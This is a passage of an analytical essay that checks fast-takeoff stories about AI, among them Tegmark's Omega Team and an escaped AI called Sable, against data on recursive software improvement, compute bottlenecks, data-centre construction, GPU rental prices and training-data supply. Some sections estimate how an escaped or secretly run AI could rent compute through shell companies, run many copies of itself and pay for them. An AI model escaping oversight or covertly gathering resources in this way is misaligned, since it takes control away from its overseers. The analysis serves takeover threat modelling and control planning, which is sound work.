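These are years of overall progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from added compute. Three years of overall progress through software alone therefore requires six years of software progress, or 24 doublings at one every three months. With the median speed-up, a doubling takes 11 days, so 24 take nine months even if the pace never rises. The 60 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the initial jump. The feedback matters more for the 20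 percent figure, because ten years of overall progress in one year requires 80 doublings, or one every four and a half days.

Several of the simulation's assumptions favour faster progress. AI has fully automated the research, no company pauses to check what its systems are doing, and each doubling of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) keeps improving the AI as much as it did in the past. The simulation also assumes that the chips available for AI development stop increasing on the day of full automation, which slows progress. Davidson and Houlden tell readers not to trust the exact numbers. They do stand by the broad finding that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

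That ceiling partly depends on the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to do all the research will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than the best possible software, and they assume r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. They start with the human brain, which by one estimate uses about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. If the AI took 10^28 FLOP to train, it would be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, and they widen that figure to a range of two to six. They then add four to ten more because software could improve on the brain. A person takes in perhaps a billion data points in thirty years, which is very few for a brain with 10^14 synapses, and most of that data has nothing to do with AI research. The brain also sends signals slowly, and people have to pool what they know by talking.

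Davidson and Houlden call this the most uncertain part of their model, and measured progress gives little support for such large numbers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that efficiency has improved by a factor of 700 since 2019, measured by the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text. The low end of Davidson and Houlden's range is more than a thousand times as large. Still, six orders of magnitude would be enough for the slower takeover stories, and nobody has shown that the limit is lower.

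Even with every parameter at its most favourable value, the simulation doesn't produce a takeoff in a weekend. The first doubling takes just under three days, and ten doublings take about ten days. That would still be fast by any ordinary standard and would leave rivals and governments very little time to respond, but it would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

### When thinking is cheap and experiments are not

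An AI that has thought of many new training methods still has to test some of them. If the number of chips is fixed, adding more researchers eventually only lengthens the wait to run experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI raised this objection. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, restates it in economists' terms and then answers it.

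Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. The usual choice here is the CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute for research and L is research labour, human or artificial. Each is set to 1 at today's level. Davidson sets the share parameter α, which is the weight of compute, to one half. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

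When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and so does the labour term in the formula. With compute still at 1, the speed therefore cannot exceed α^(1/ρ), which is 2^(−1/ρ) when α is one half. At ρ = −0.2 this limit is 2^5, or 32. The table compares such limits with the effect of Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in labour.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
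|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 times | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. If that value held for AI research, even an endless supply of superhuman researchers would make software progress less than six times as fast as it is now. To fit the Omegas' progress into a weekend with r at 1.2, the first doubling would have to be about 190 times as fast as recent ones, which took three months each. That is possible only if ρ is above −0.13, closer to zero than any estimate Davidson cites.

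Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. Their method assumes that a company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that does the job. If compute becomes cheaper and the company buys so much more that compute's share of the budget rises, compute is replacing people and the elasticity is above 1. If the share falls, the company needs the two together and the elasticity is below 1.

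Their baseline version gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute relative to wages halves. Compute and researchers replace each other easily, so adding researchers can raise research output without limit, even if compute stays fixed.

The other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers learn mainly from tests close in size to the largest models, so it divides a company's research compute by the compute used in its frontier training. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

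Both results come from the same budgets. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and staff took up a falling share of research spending. Companies were shifting money towards the input that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace the other. But frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is priced per experiment, companies were spending a growing share on the input that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. The answer depends on whether a researcher needs a certain amount of compute or a certain fraction of a frontier training run, and the spending data don't show which.

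The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. They warn that it could make their second result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 percent. The baseline result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to below 1, at 0.89, although they describe all their checks as qualitatively similar. Both are co-authors of Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

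### Davidson's replies

Davidson wrote before Whitfill and Wu published, but his most important reply applies directly to their second version. He argues that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only as a way to run them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and those need more compute as the frontier advances. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against the strict version of the objection but a weaker one against a milder version, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute rose enormously in the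 same decade and may have made up for the drop in near-frontier experiments.

Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Eth and Davidson mention that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Chan and colleagues treat the question as open and note that researchers may still learn little from small experiments about which methods work at ever larger sizes. A company can predict how well a known training method will work at a thousand times the scale without knowing whether a new method will work at that scale.

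Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, while the loop would change it by factors of thousands. The estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a ρ nearer zero, perhaps because firms learn to reorganize around whatever is plentiful, and he thinks fast-thinking AIs could do this in days or weeks. Reorganizing a laboratory doesn't make its chips faster, though. His arguments are reasons to distrust the estimate of −0.4, but they don't establish a better one.

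Davidson bases his own estimate on what unlimited talented researchers could do with today's chips. They could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, remove bugs before they waste a run and tune every part of the system. He finds a ceiling below 10 times the present speed implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic who expects less from such savings will accept a lower ceiling. He also writes that values within his range give similar results in the early stages of the loop. But with 900 times the labour, the formula gives 30 times the speed at ρ = 0 and about 10 times at ρ = −0.2, a large difference for anyone trying to predict how much warning the world would get.

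He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises by five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware. That would be about five years of progress at the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year. The later simulation assumes that ρ is exactly 0, which he had said was probably a bit too high. Its estimates of 60 and 20 percent therefore exclude the possibility of a hard ceiling and should be somewhat lower.

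### Did past progress depend on growing compute?

Every estimate of r comes from years when researchers' compute was growing every year. If the added compute produced some of the gains, these estimates are too high for an AI whose hardware stays the same.

There is evidence that gains in efficiency have depended on the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a study of the sources of these gains by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), which found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the resulting rates for the main phase of training as a 1.5-fold improvement a year at small scale and a 2.5-fold improvement at the frontier. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 20 months at small scale and every nine months at the frontier, so someone who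 had kept the same small computer throughout would have seen less than half as many doublings.

Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for this with older data. They cut r from 3 to 1.7 because OpenAI had found a doubling time of 16 months for image recognition at a fixed level of ability, compared with Epoch's nine months. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a somewhat larger cut. Using those figures instead, with the other steps unchanged, gives a final r of about 0.9 rather than 1.2. This calculation is too rough to count as a new estimate, but it shows that a small change can move the central guess from a loop that speeds up to one that slows down.

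The finding may overstate the problem. An AI confined to one cluster would look for methods that suit that cluster, whereas human researchers had little reason to search a single scale thoroughly because they always expected a bigger machine the next year. The cluster would also be enormous by past standards, so the AI could use methods that only help in large training runs.

### Waiting for a model to train

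Even with plenty of chips and good ideas, a new model takes time to train. Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. An AI that had to train each successor that way would get through about four generations a year, however quickly it thought. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay separately from how much each improvement helps research and how fast improvements become harder to find. The delay lasts from a discovery until it makes the next researcher better, so it includes training, evaluating and deploying the new model.

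A laboratory can shorten training by giving up some of its efficiency gains. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the company uses a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. In a variant of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the length of training has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and the probability of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changes. This result doesn't settle the objection that perhaps training can't always be shortened on demand, because the variant assumes that it can.

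The Omegas' schedule requires an impractically large gain in training efficiency. Cutting a three-month run to one hour would require training to become about 2,000 times as efficient. Efficiency would have to double eleven times just to shorten the run, without making the model any more capable.

Prometheus would have to improve without training from scratch, which is possible up to a point. Developers can give a finished model better tools, better instructions or a short round of extra training. Eth and Davidson report that a single such technique often improves performance in a particular area as much as five times the training compute would (a little over two doublings), and occasionally as much as a hundred times would (between six and seven doublings). An AI that found several of these techniques in a day could improve a great deal by Friday night. To keep improving, it would have to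 find more of them for the same underlying model, and Davidson and Houlden suspect that the returns from doing so diminish sharply.

### Is the loop already running?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, ask whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration yet. They study a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research yields better algorithms. For each step, they ask what percentage gain a one percent gain in the previous step produces, then multiply the answers together. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without added staff or chips.

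They calculate that the loop crosses this threshold if each added point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the current figure at roughly 9 percent, based on what engineers report about their own work. Because the gains compound, a 15-point rise in the index over a year would make research eight times as productive at 15 percent a point, but only 3.6 times as productive at 9 percent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and note that the return seems to be rising. The calculation also dates from September 2026, before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. One of the inputs it needs is how much compute companies' AI researchers use, which companies don't publish.

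Human work still limits how fast AI can speed up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. More efficient software provides more AI labour for the tasks AI already does, but only more capable software reduces the share left to people. While much of that share remains, it limits how much the extra AI labour can speed up research. The paper leaves the computing power needed for experiments to later research, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion are easier to meet than the real ones.

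The loop could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some kinds of improvement much more than others, especially those that a computer can check. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI removes almost all of the compute that one of them needs, the total only falls by about half. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already gets half of the performance the hardware allows, even the best AI programmer can only double it. To people inside a laboratory, this burst of progress would look like the start of an intelligence explosion until the easy improvements ran out.

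Even if the loop kept going, an AI might improve only at the abilities it uses to improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to write better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful for valuable work elsewhere. An AI could become superhuman in the narrow capabilities while improving slowly in the broad ones, if the broad ones need data that a cluster can't produce by itself. Prometheus starts out as this kind of narrow system, yet by Sunday night it has made a film that people will pay to watch.

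## How much computing power could it buy or build, and how soon?

An AI that has gained all it can from better software could still grow by adding chips, either by renting them or by having people build data centres for it. In Tegmark's story, the Omega Team rents computing power from the first weekend and starts building data centres about three months later.

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a published estimate. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4's. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but the later GPT-5 took only about 6 × 10^25, so newer models don't always need bigger runs. Companies seldom disclose these figures, and some later models may have taken more.

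Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with 1,037 megawatts for the computers alone. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene has 824. Epoch estimates these figures from permits, company statements and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. About 80 percent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing capacity. In June, Epoch expected it to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July.

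The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Only ten sites or expansions have set the record in that time, and when Epoch allowed for errors in its data, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which relays Epoch's figures on chip sales, gives the same rate of 3.3 for all the world's AI chips since 2022. This is very fast for heavy industry, but the Omegas' income doubles about 640 times as fast over their first weekend.

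### How long does a data centre take?

The wait for more compute depends on how much of it the buyer wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| Spending on compute | What the buyer has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | One to two years |
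| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | Two to three years |
| $30 billion | Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | Two years |
| $300 billion | Pay for a new advanced chip factory | Four to five years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to construction time. Some builders have been much quicker. xAI finished the first Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch's timeline for Colossus 2 goes from nothing in February 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 H100s running by October. The timeline for Meta's Hyperion starts in December 2024 and shows no working capacity until January 2028, when the site should open with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s.

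So a rich company can build a data centre within months, but typical data centres take longer, and so far the largest do too. The fastest gigawatt sites take two years or less from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI (2025). When Epoch AI can see only that a roof is complete, it assumes another 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

The Omegas could afford to build their own computing site. The hardware for the second phase of the first Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, or about 100 days of their income at $100 million a day. If they started in the third month and matched xAI's record, their first site would open around the seventh month. At a more usual pace, it would open in the second or third year, which roughly fits the two years Tegmark allows for the team's new hardware.

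Secrecy would be harder, because shell companies can hide who owns a gigawatt site but not the site itself. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September, Epoch had used public evidence to map 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

### Chips, memory and electricity

An AI chip needs a processor, several stacks of very fast memory and a packaging step that joins them closely. In April 2025, Dean expected memory and packaging to be the tightest constraints, limiting growth in chip output to a factor of about 1.65 a year through 2027. He expected better designs to make each unit of chip area 1.35 times as powerful each year, so the total computing power produced would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year. After 2027, he expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip output to a factor of about 1.25 a year.

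Supply has grown faster than he expected, but chips are still scarce. Tunguz, an investor, reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B200, the chip that followed the H100 generation, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". More money would not quickly fix the shortage. Most of the machines in advanced chip factories come from one Dutch company, ASML, and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Installing them and learning to run them well takes more time.

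Electricity limits where companies can build. Archdesk, a construction software company, cites estimates from the property firm JLL that a grid connection for a new 50-megawatt data centre takes about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam. It also cites Sightline Climate, which counted about 16 gigawatts of data centres due for completion in 2026, with only about 5 gigawatts under construction. SynMax, which sells data on such projects, found that developers had announced over 30 gigawatts for 2026 and that about 10 gigawatts was likely to arrive. Archdesk and SynMax both have something to sell, and the totals they give differ, but in each case about a third of the planned capacity was under construction or judged likely to arrive.

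Data centres can run without a grid connection for a while. The one in Abilene, for example, was to start on gas generators at the site and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Local politics can take longer to deal with. Lordstown, which is getting one Stargate site, has banned future data centres, and residents are opposing another Stargate site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

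Money is not yet the main limit for the largest companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had capital spending of $413 billion in 2025, projected to reach $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Epoch concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but it also expected capital spending at five large technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026.

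An AI might shorten some of the waits by designing sites better or directing construction robots, which Epoch considers possible but very speculative. The slowdown Epoch forecast had not appeared by mid-2026, when the single-site record was still on trend. No site is likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but Epoch expects the record to return to its trend soon after.

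### What an income buys

Suppose an AI tries to pay for a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 working at 40 percent of its rated speed does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would take about 350 million chip-hours. According to Dean's figures, a B200 is two and a half times as fast, so the run would take about 140 million chip-hours on B200s.

Old chips have not become cheap, contrary to what many people expected. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) gives a median posted price of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for the newest group of chips, which includes the B200, up from $2.12 two years earlier. The median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Both groups also contain weaker chips, so the medians are rough guides. For the H100 alone, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a market median near $3.39, and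 *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025) gives Amazon's price for prepaid blocks as $5.97.

At $5.45 an hour, the run costs about $760 million on B200s. On H100s it costs $560 million at the lowest of these prices, $1.2 billion at Narahari's median and $2.1 billion at Amazon's price. The table compares the B200 figure with the Omegas' income at three points in the story, assuming they spend all of it on this run.

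| Income a day | Days of income to pay for the run | B200s it can rent at once | The same in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first Sunday) | 760 | 7,600 | 19,000 |
| $10 million (first month of the media business) | 76 | 76,000 | 190,000 |
| $100 million (third month) | 7.6 | 760,000 | 1.9 million |

On microtask income alone, the run would take over two years. Colossus 2 could do it in 13 days, so the Omegas' model would be far behind by the time they finished. With $10 million a day, the run becomes realistic, taking two and a half months on about as much hardware as the first Colossus had in early 2025. But the team would have to find that many chips in one well-connected cluster, because training across several distant sites is still uncommon.

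With $100 million a day, the team would run out of available chips before it ran out of money. It would need the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s at once, and the largest data centre in the world has just over half that. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. The team would therefore be bidding against the leading laboratories. Ordinary demand had already doubled the price of a B200 in six weeks. An unknown customer asking for 760,000 of them would push the price up further and attract a lot of attention.

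Small amounts are much easier to get. Epoch reports, for example, that Amazon offers 512 chips for up to two weeks and Google offers up to 1,024, with a few hours' or days' notice. The $21,000 implied for the Omegas' first night would rent about 480 B200s for eight hours, which is within those limits. By Sunday they would need the equivalent of 15 of Amazon's reservations, which their shell companies could spread among several suppliers.

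An AI inside a laboratory starts with the computing power the laboratory already has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI significantly more. At Narahari's price, renting a million H100s would cost $81 million a day. An AI outside a laboratory has to earn that money, though some scenarios assume it steals computing power instead.

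### How many copies could it run?

Dean's forecast uses the example of a finished model with ten trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Stored at four bits each, they fill 5 terabytes of memory. All copies of the model running on a chip can share the parameters, but each copy needs its own working memory for the text it is processing, about 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens.

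Dean assumes the model runs on an inference chip that he expects a leading company to design for itself by 2027. Each chip would have the computing power of 100 H100s and almost 18 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and the working memory of 440 copies. A thousand chips could then run 440,000 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second. Dean takes human thought to be about ten words a second, so each copy would think perhaps three or four times as fast as a person. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. That would suit a problem that has to be solved one step at a time, but total output would fall by a factor of about 15.

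The larger count looks optimistic. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so running 440 copies on one chip at 45 tokens a second takes 4 × 10^17 operations a second, the theoretical maximum for this kind of chip even with fast four-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of that maximum, the thousand chips would support closer to 180,000 copies.

The same calculation works for existing hardware. If the 2,000 GPUs that Sable has after its escape are H100s, they could run about 1,800 copies of the model at 45 tokens a second each, using eight-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. Colossus 2 could run about a million. Either could run about ten times as many copies of a model with a tenth of the parameters.

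Renting 2,000 H100s at Narahari's median price costs about $163,000 a day, or $90 per copy. A copy that did the work of a skilled professional around the clock would earn many times that if it could find customers. The Omegas' income of $1 million a day would support about 17,000 copies on rented B200s. An escaped AI with a modest income could therefore have many copies working for it within days, but it would need years to pay for training a better successor on the scale of Grok 4.

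### AI 2027's chips and the real ones

AI 2027's hardware forecast has held up well. Dean expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch counts 20.2 million sold by then. The forecast may have been this close partly because two errors cancelled out. If the stock grew 3.3-fold during 2025, it was only about 6 million at the end of 2024, but Dean had put it at 8.5 million and expected slower growth.

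Dean's growth rate of 2.25 times a year now looks too low. At 3.3 times a year, the stock would reach about 67 million by the end of 2026, compared with his forecast of 40 million. It would pass 100 million, his forecast for the end of 2027, about eight months early. Even at 2.7 times a year, the bottom of the published range, it would reach 55 million by the end of 2026.

He was also roughly right about how many chips the leading company would have. He expected it to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of that year.

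The forecast's training runs are harder to match with real ones. AI 2027 has a run of 10^27 FLOP finishing in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10^27 in February 2026. Grok 4's training run is half the size of the first. Companies had the chips for larger runs, and Colossus 2 could do 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. Companies seem to have used more of their chips for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments, unless they made larger runs that no one has estimated. AI 2027's next run, of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, would occupy all of Colossus 2 for 17 months. The forecast allows about a year for it, so a company would need one and a half sites of that size.

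A world shortage of chips can't explain why AI progress has fallen behind the scenario's pace, because the chips arrived on schedule.

### Could human-level AI need far less?

All of these calculations assume that AI will keep needing about as much compute as it does now. The human brain is a good reason to doubt that. In Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second, the rated speed of one H100, was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He was very unsure, but he gave less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP a second, about what Colossus 2 can do.

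At that speed, a human lifetime's learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could do that learning on rented H100s for about $2.4 million, which the Omegas earn from microtasks in two and a half days.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in 2025 that someone will find such software. He doesn't think language models will reach superintelligence, and he expects a design closer to the way the brain learns to replace them. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is a fairly uniform learning system that a small genome can specify. It has hardly changed since prehistory, yet people have used it to develop farming, science and spacecraft. He takes this to mean that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet found.

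Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could run, and even learn everything from scratch, on one gaming graphics card. He expects training to need a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. Renting chips for a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 that year would cost about $47,000. He thinks getting from a clearly important design to superintelligence would take at most about thirty person-years of research and two years of calendar time, and possibly just one training run. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to try, and limits on large data centres would do little to stop them.

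Critics have attacked nearly every step. One objection is about memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If each needs one byte, an artificial copy would need 100 terabytes, which is the memory of over a thousand H100s and far more than any gaming card has. This may overstate the need, because nobody knows how many synapses intellectual work requires, but an estimate of the hardware still has to include memory as well as operations per second.

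Other critics doubt that the design is close, because profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier. Byrnes accepts this but points to exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Several recent alternatives to the transformer have matched it without doing much better, which some critics read as a sign that most gains come from scale. It could also mean that all of these designs share a weakness that the brain doesn't have. In Byrnes's favour, researchers have only recently been able to run many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime's learning.

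The brain shows that efficient intelligence is possible, but not how soon anyone will work out how to build it. The first human-level AI could need the world's largest cluster even if a later one fits on a single chip. Progress so far has come with larger and larger data centres, and nobody has shown a small system that learns as the brain does. A breakthrough in efficiency therefore looks unlikely within the next few years, though a plan for controlling AI should still allow for one.

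If it did happen, chip shortages would no longer prevent a fast takeoff. An AI searching for the new design could also test many of its ideas on small machines, so the limits on experiments would matter less. The size of the AI workforce would still depend on the hardware. At one human-level mind per H100, Sable's 2,000 GPUs could run the equivalent of a small company's staff, and Colossus 2 could run the equivalent of a city's workforce. Colossus 2's owner would have that advantage only if it also knew the design.

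## Would it run out of data to learn from?

A brain-like design might need little hardware, but it would still need data to learn from. In Tegmark's story, a copy of much of the web and a few hundred films are enough. In the Nautilus text, Prometheus reads a few million books on Friday and, like a child, can learn whatever it wants from the data it has.

Three million books come to about 300 billion tokens, at 100,000 tokens a book. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many. Prometheus's books alone would therefore be far too little data for today's methods, though the rest of its copy of the web might make up the difference. Even unlimited stored material might not teach it to make films or run a company, because some skills depend on reactions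 that nobody has recorded yet.

### How much text does a model need?

A language model learns by guessing the next token in a text and adjusting its parameters after each batch of guesses. Larger models can learn more, but they need more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared over 400 models of different sizes and found that, as compute grows, developers do best if they increase parameters and tokens together, doubling one whenever they double the other. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, the model that tested the rule, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times as many parameters and a quarter of the data.

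Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter means N = D/20, which gives D = √(20C/6). A run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would therefore need about 41 trillion tokens and a model of two trillion parameters. Because D grows with the square root of compute, a run with a hundred times the compute would need only ten times as many tokens, or about 410 trillion.

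Developers often depart from the rule. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that a model needs fewer tokens per parameter if the text is of higher quality.

### A forecast that the text would run out

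Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the demand for text with the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in every figure, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged only 10 to 40 percent of this good enough to use, then multiplied that amount by three to five because a model can learn more by training on the same text again. Epoch AI's summary of the work, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, gives a result of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

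The largest training sets at the time had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected them to reach the size of the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. They expected this to happen about a year earlier if developers kept giving small models extra text. At that growth rate, ten times as much text would last only about two and a half years longer. They estimated that private messages and closed social networks might add a year and a half, but using them would be a grave violation of privacy.

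Published training sets have since grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 33 trillion in 2026. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, as forecast, they would have gone from 15 trillion to 86 trillion tokens in those two years. If the largest sets now grew at that rate from V4-Pro's 33 trillion, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. At the slower pace from Llama 3 to V4-Pro, they would reach it in about 2032. But many leading companies don't publish the size of their training sets, and some of those sets may be much larger.

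Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have claimed that training data has run out or peaked, but OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this. The published figures suggest plenty of text is left, but not enough of the best kind. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique ones. Strict filtering had meant that the larger model was trained on the best material too many times, so the developers let in more ordinary web pages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers faced the same shortage but chose to repeat the best web text and leave out all the medium-quality text.

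An AI outside a laboratory could get much of this material free. About 70 percent of the training text for *Motif 3* (2026), a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, came from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, and the German team took most of its web text from the same family of public data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a set of six models from a university in Abu Dhabi, and 21.6 terabytes of its training data are public, which would fit on one or two large hard drives. The local copy of the web is one of the most believable parts of Tegmark's story.

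### Reading the same text again

A cluster with plenty of chips and a fixed amount of text can train a model on that text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, and that the gains then shrink rapidly.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much models could learn from only 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With the usual settings, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the models worse, because they began to memorize the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. To discourage memorizing, the researchers used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. They also trained several models separately and averaged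 their predictions. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute. In further training on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

These are large savings for such simple changes, but a fivefold saving would last less than two years if demand grew 2.4-fold a year. The models also stop improving at a level that depends on the text, no matter how much compute they get.

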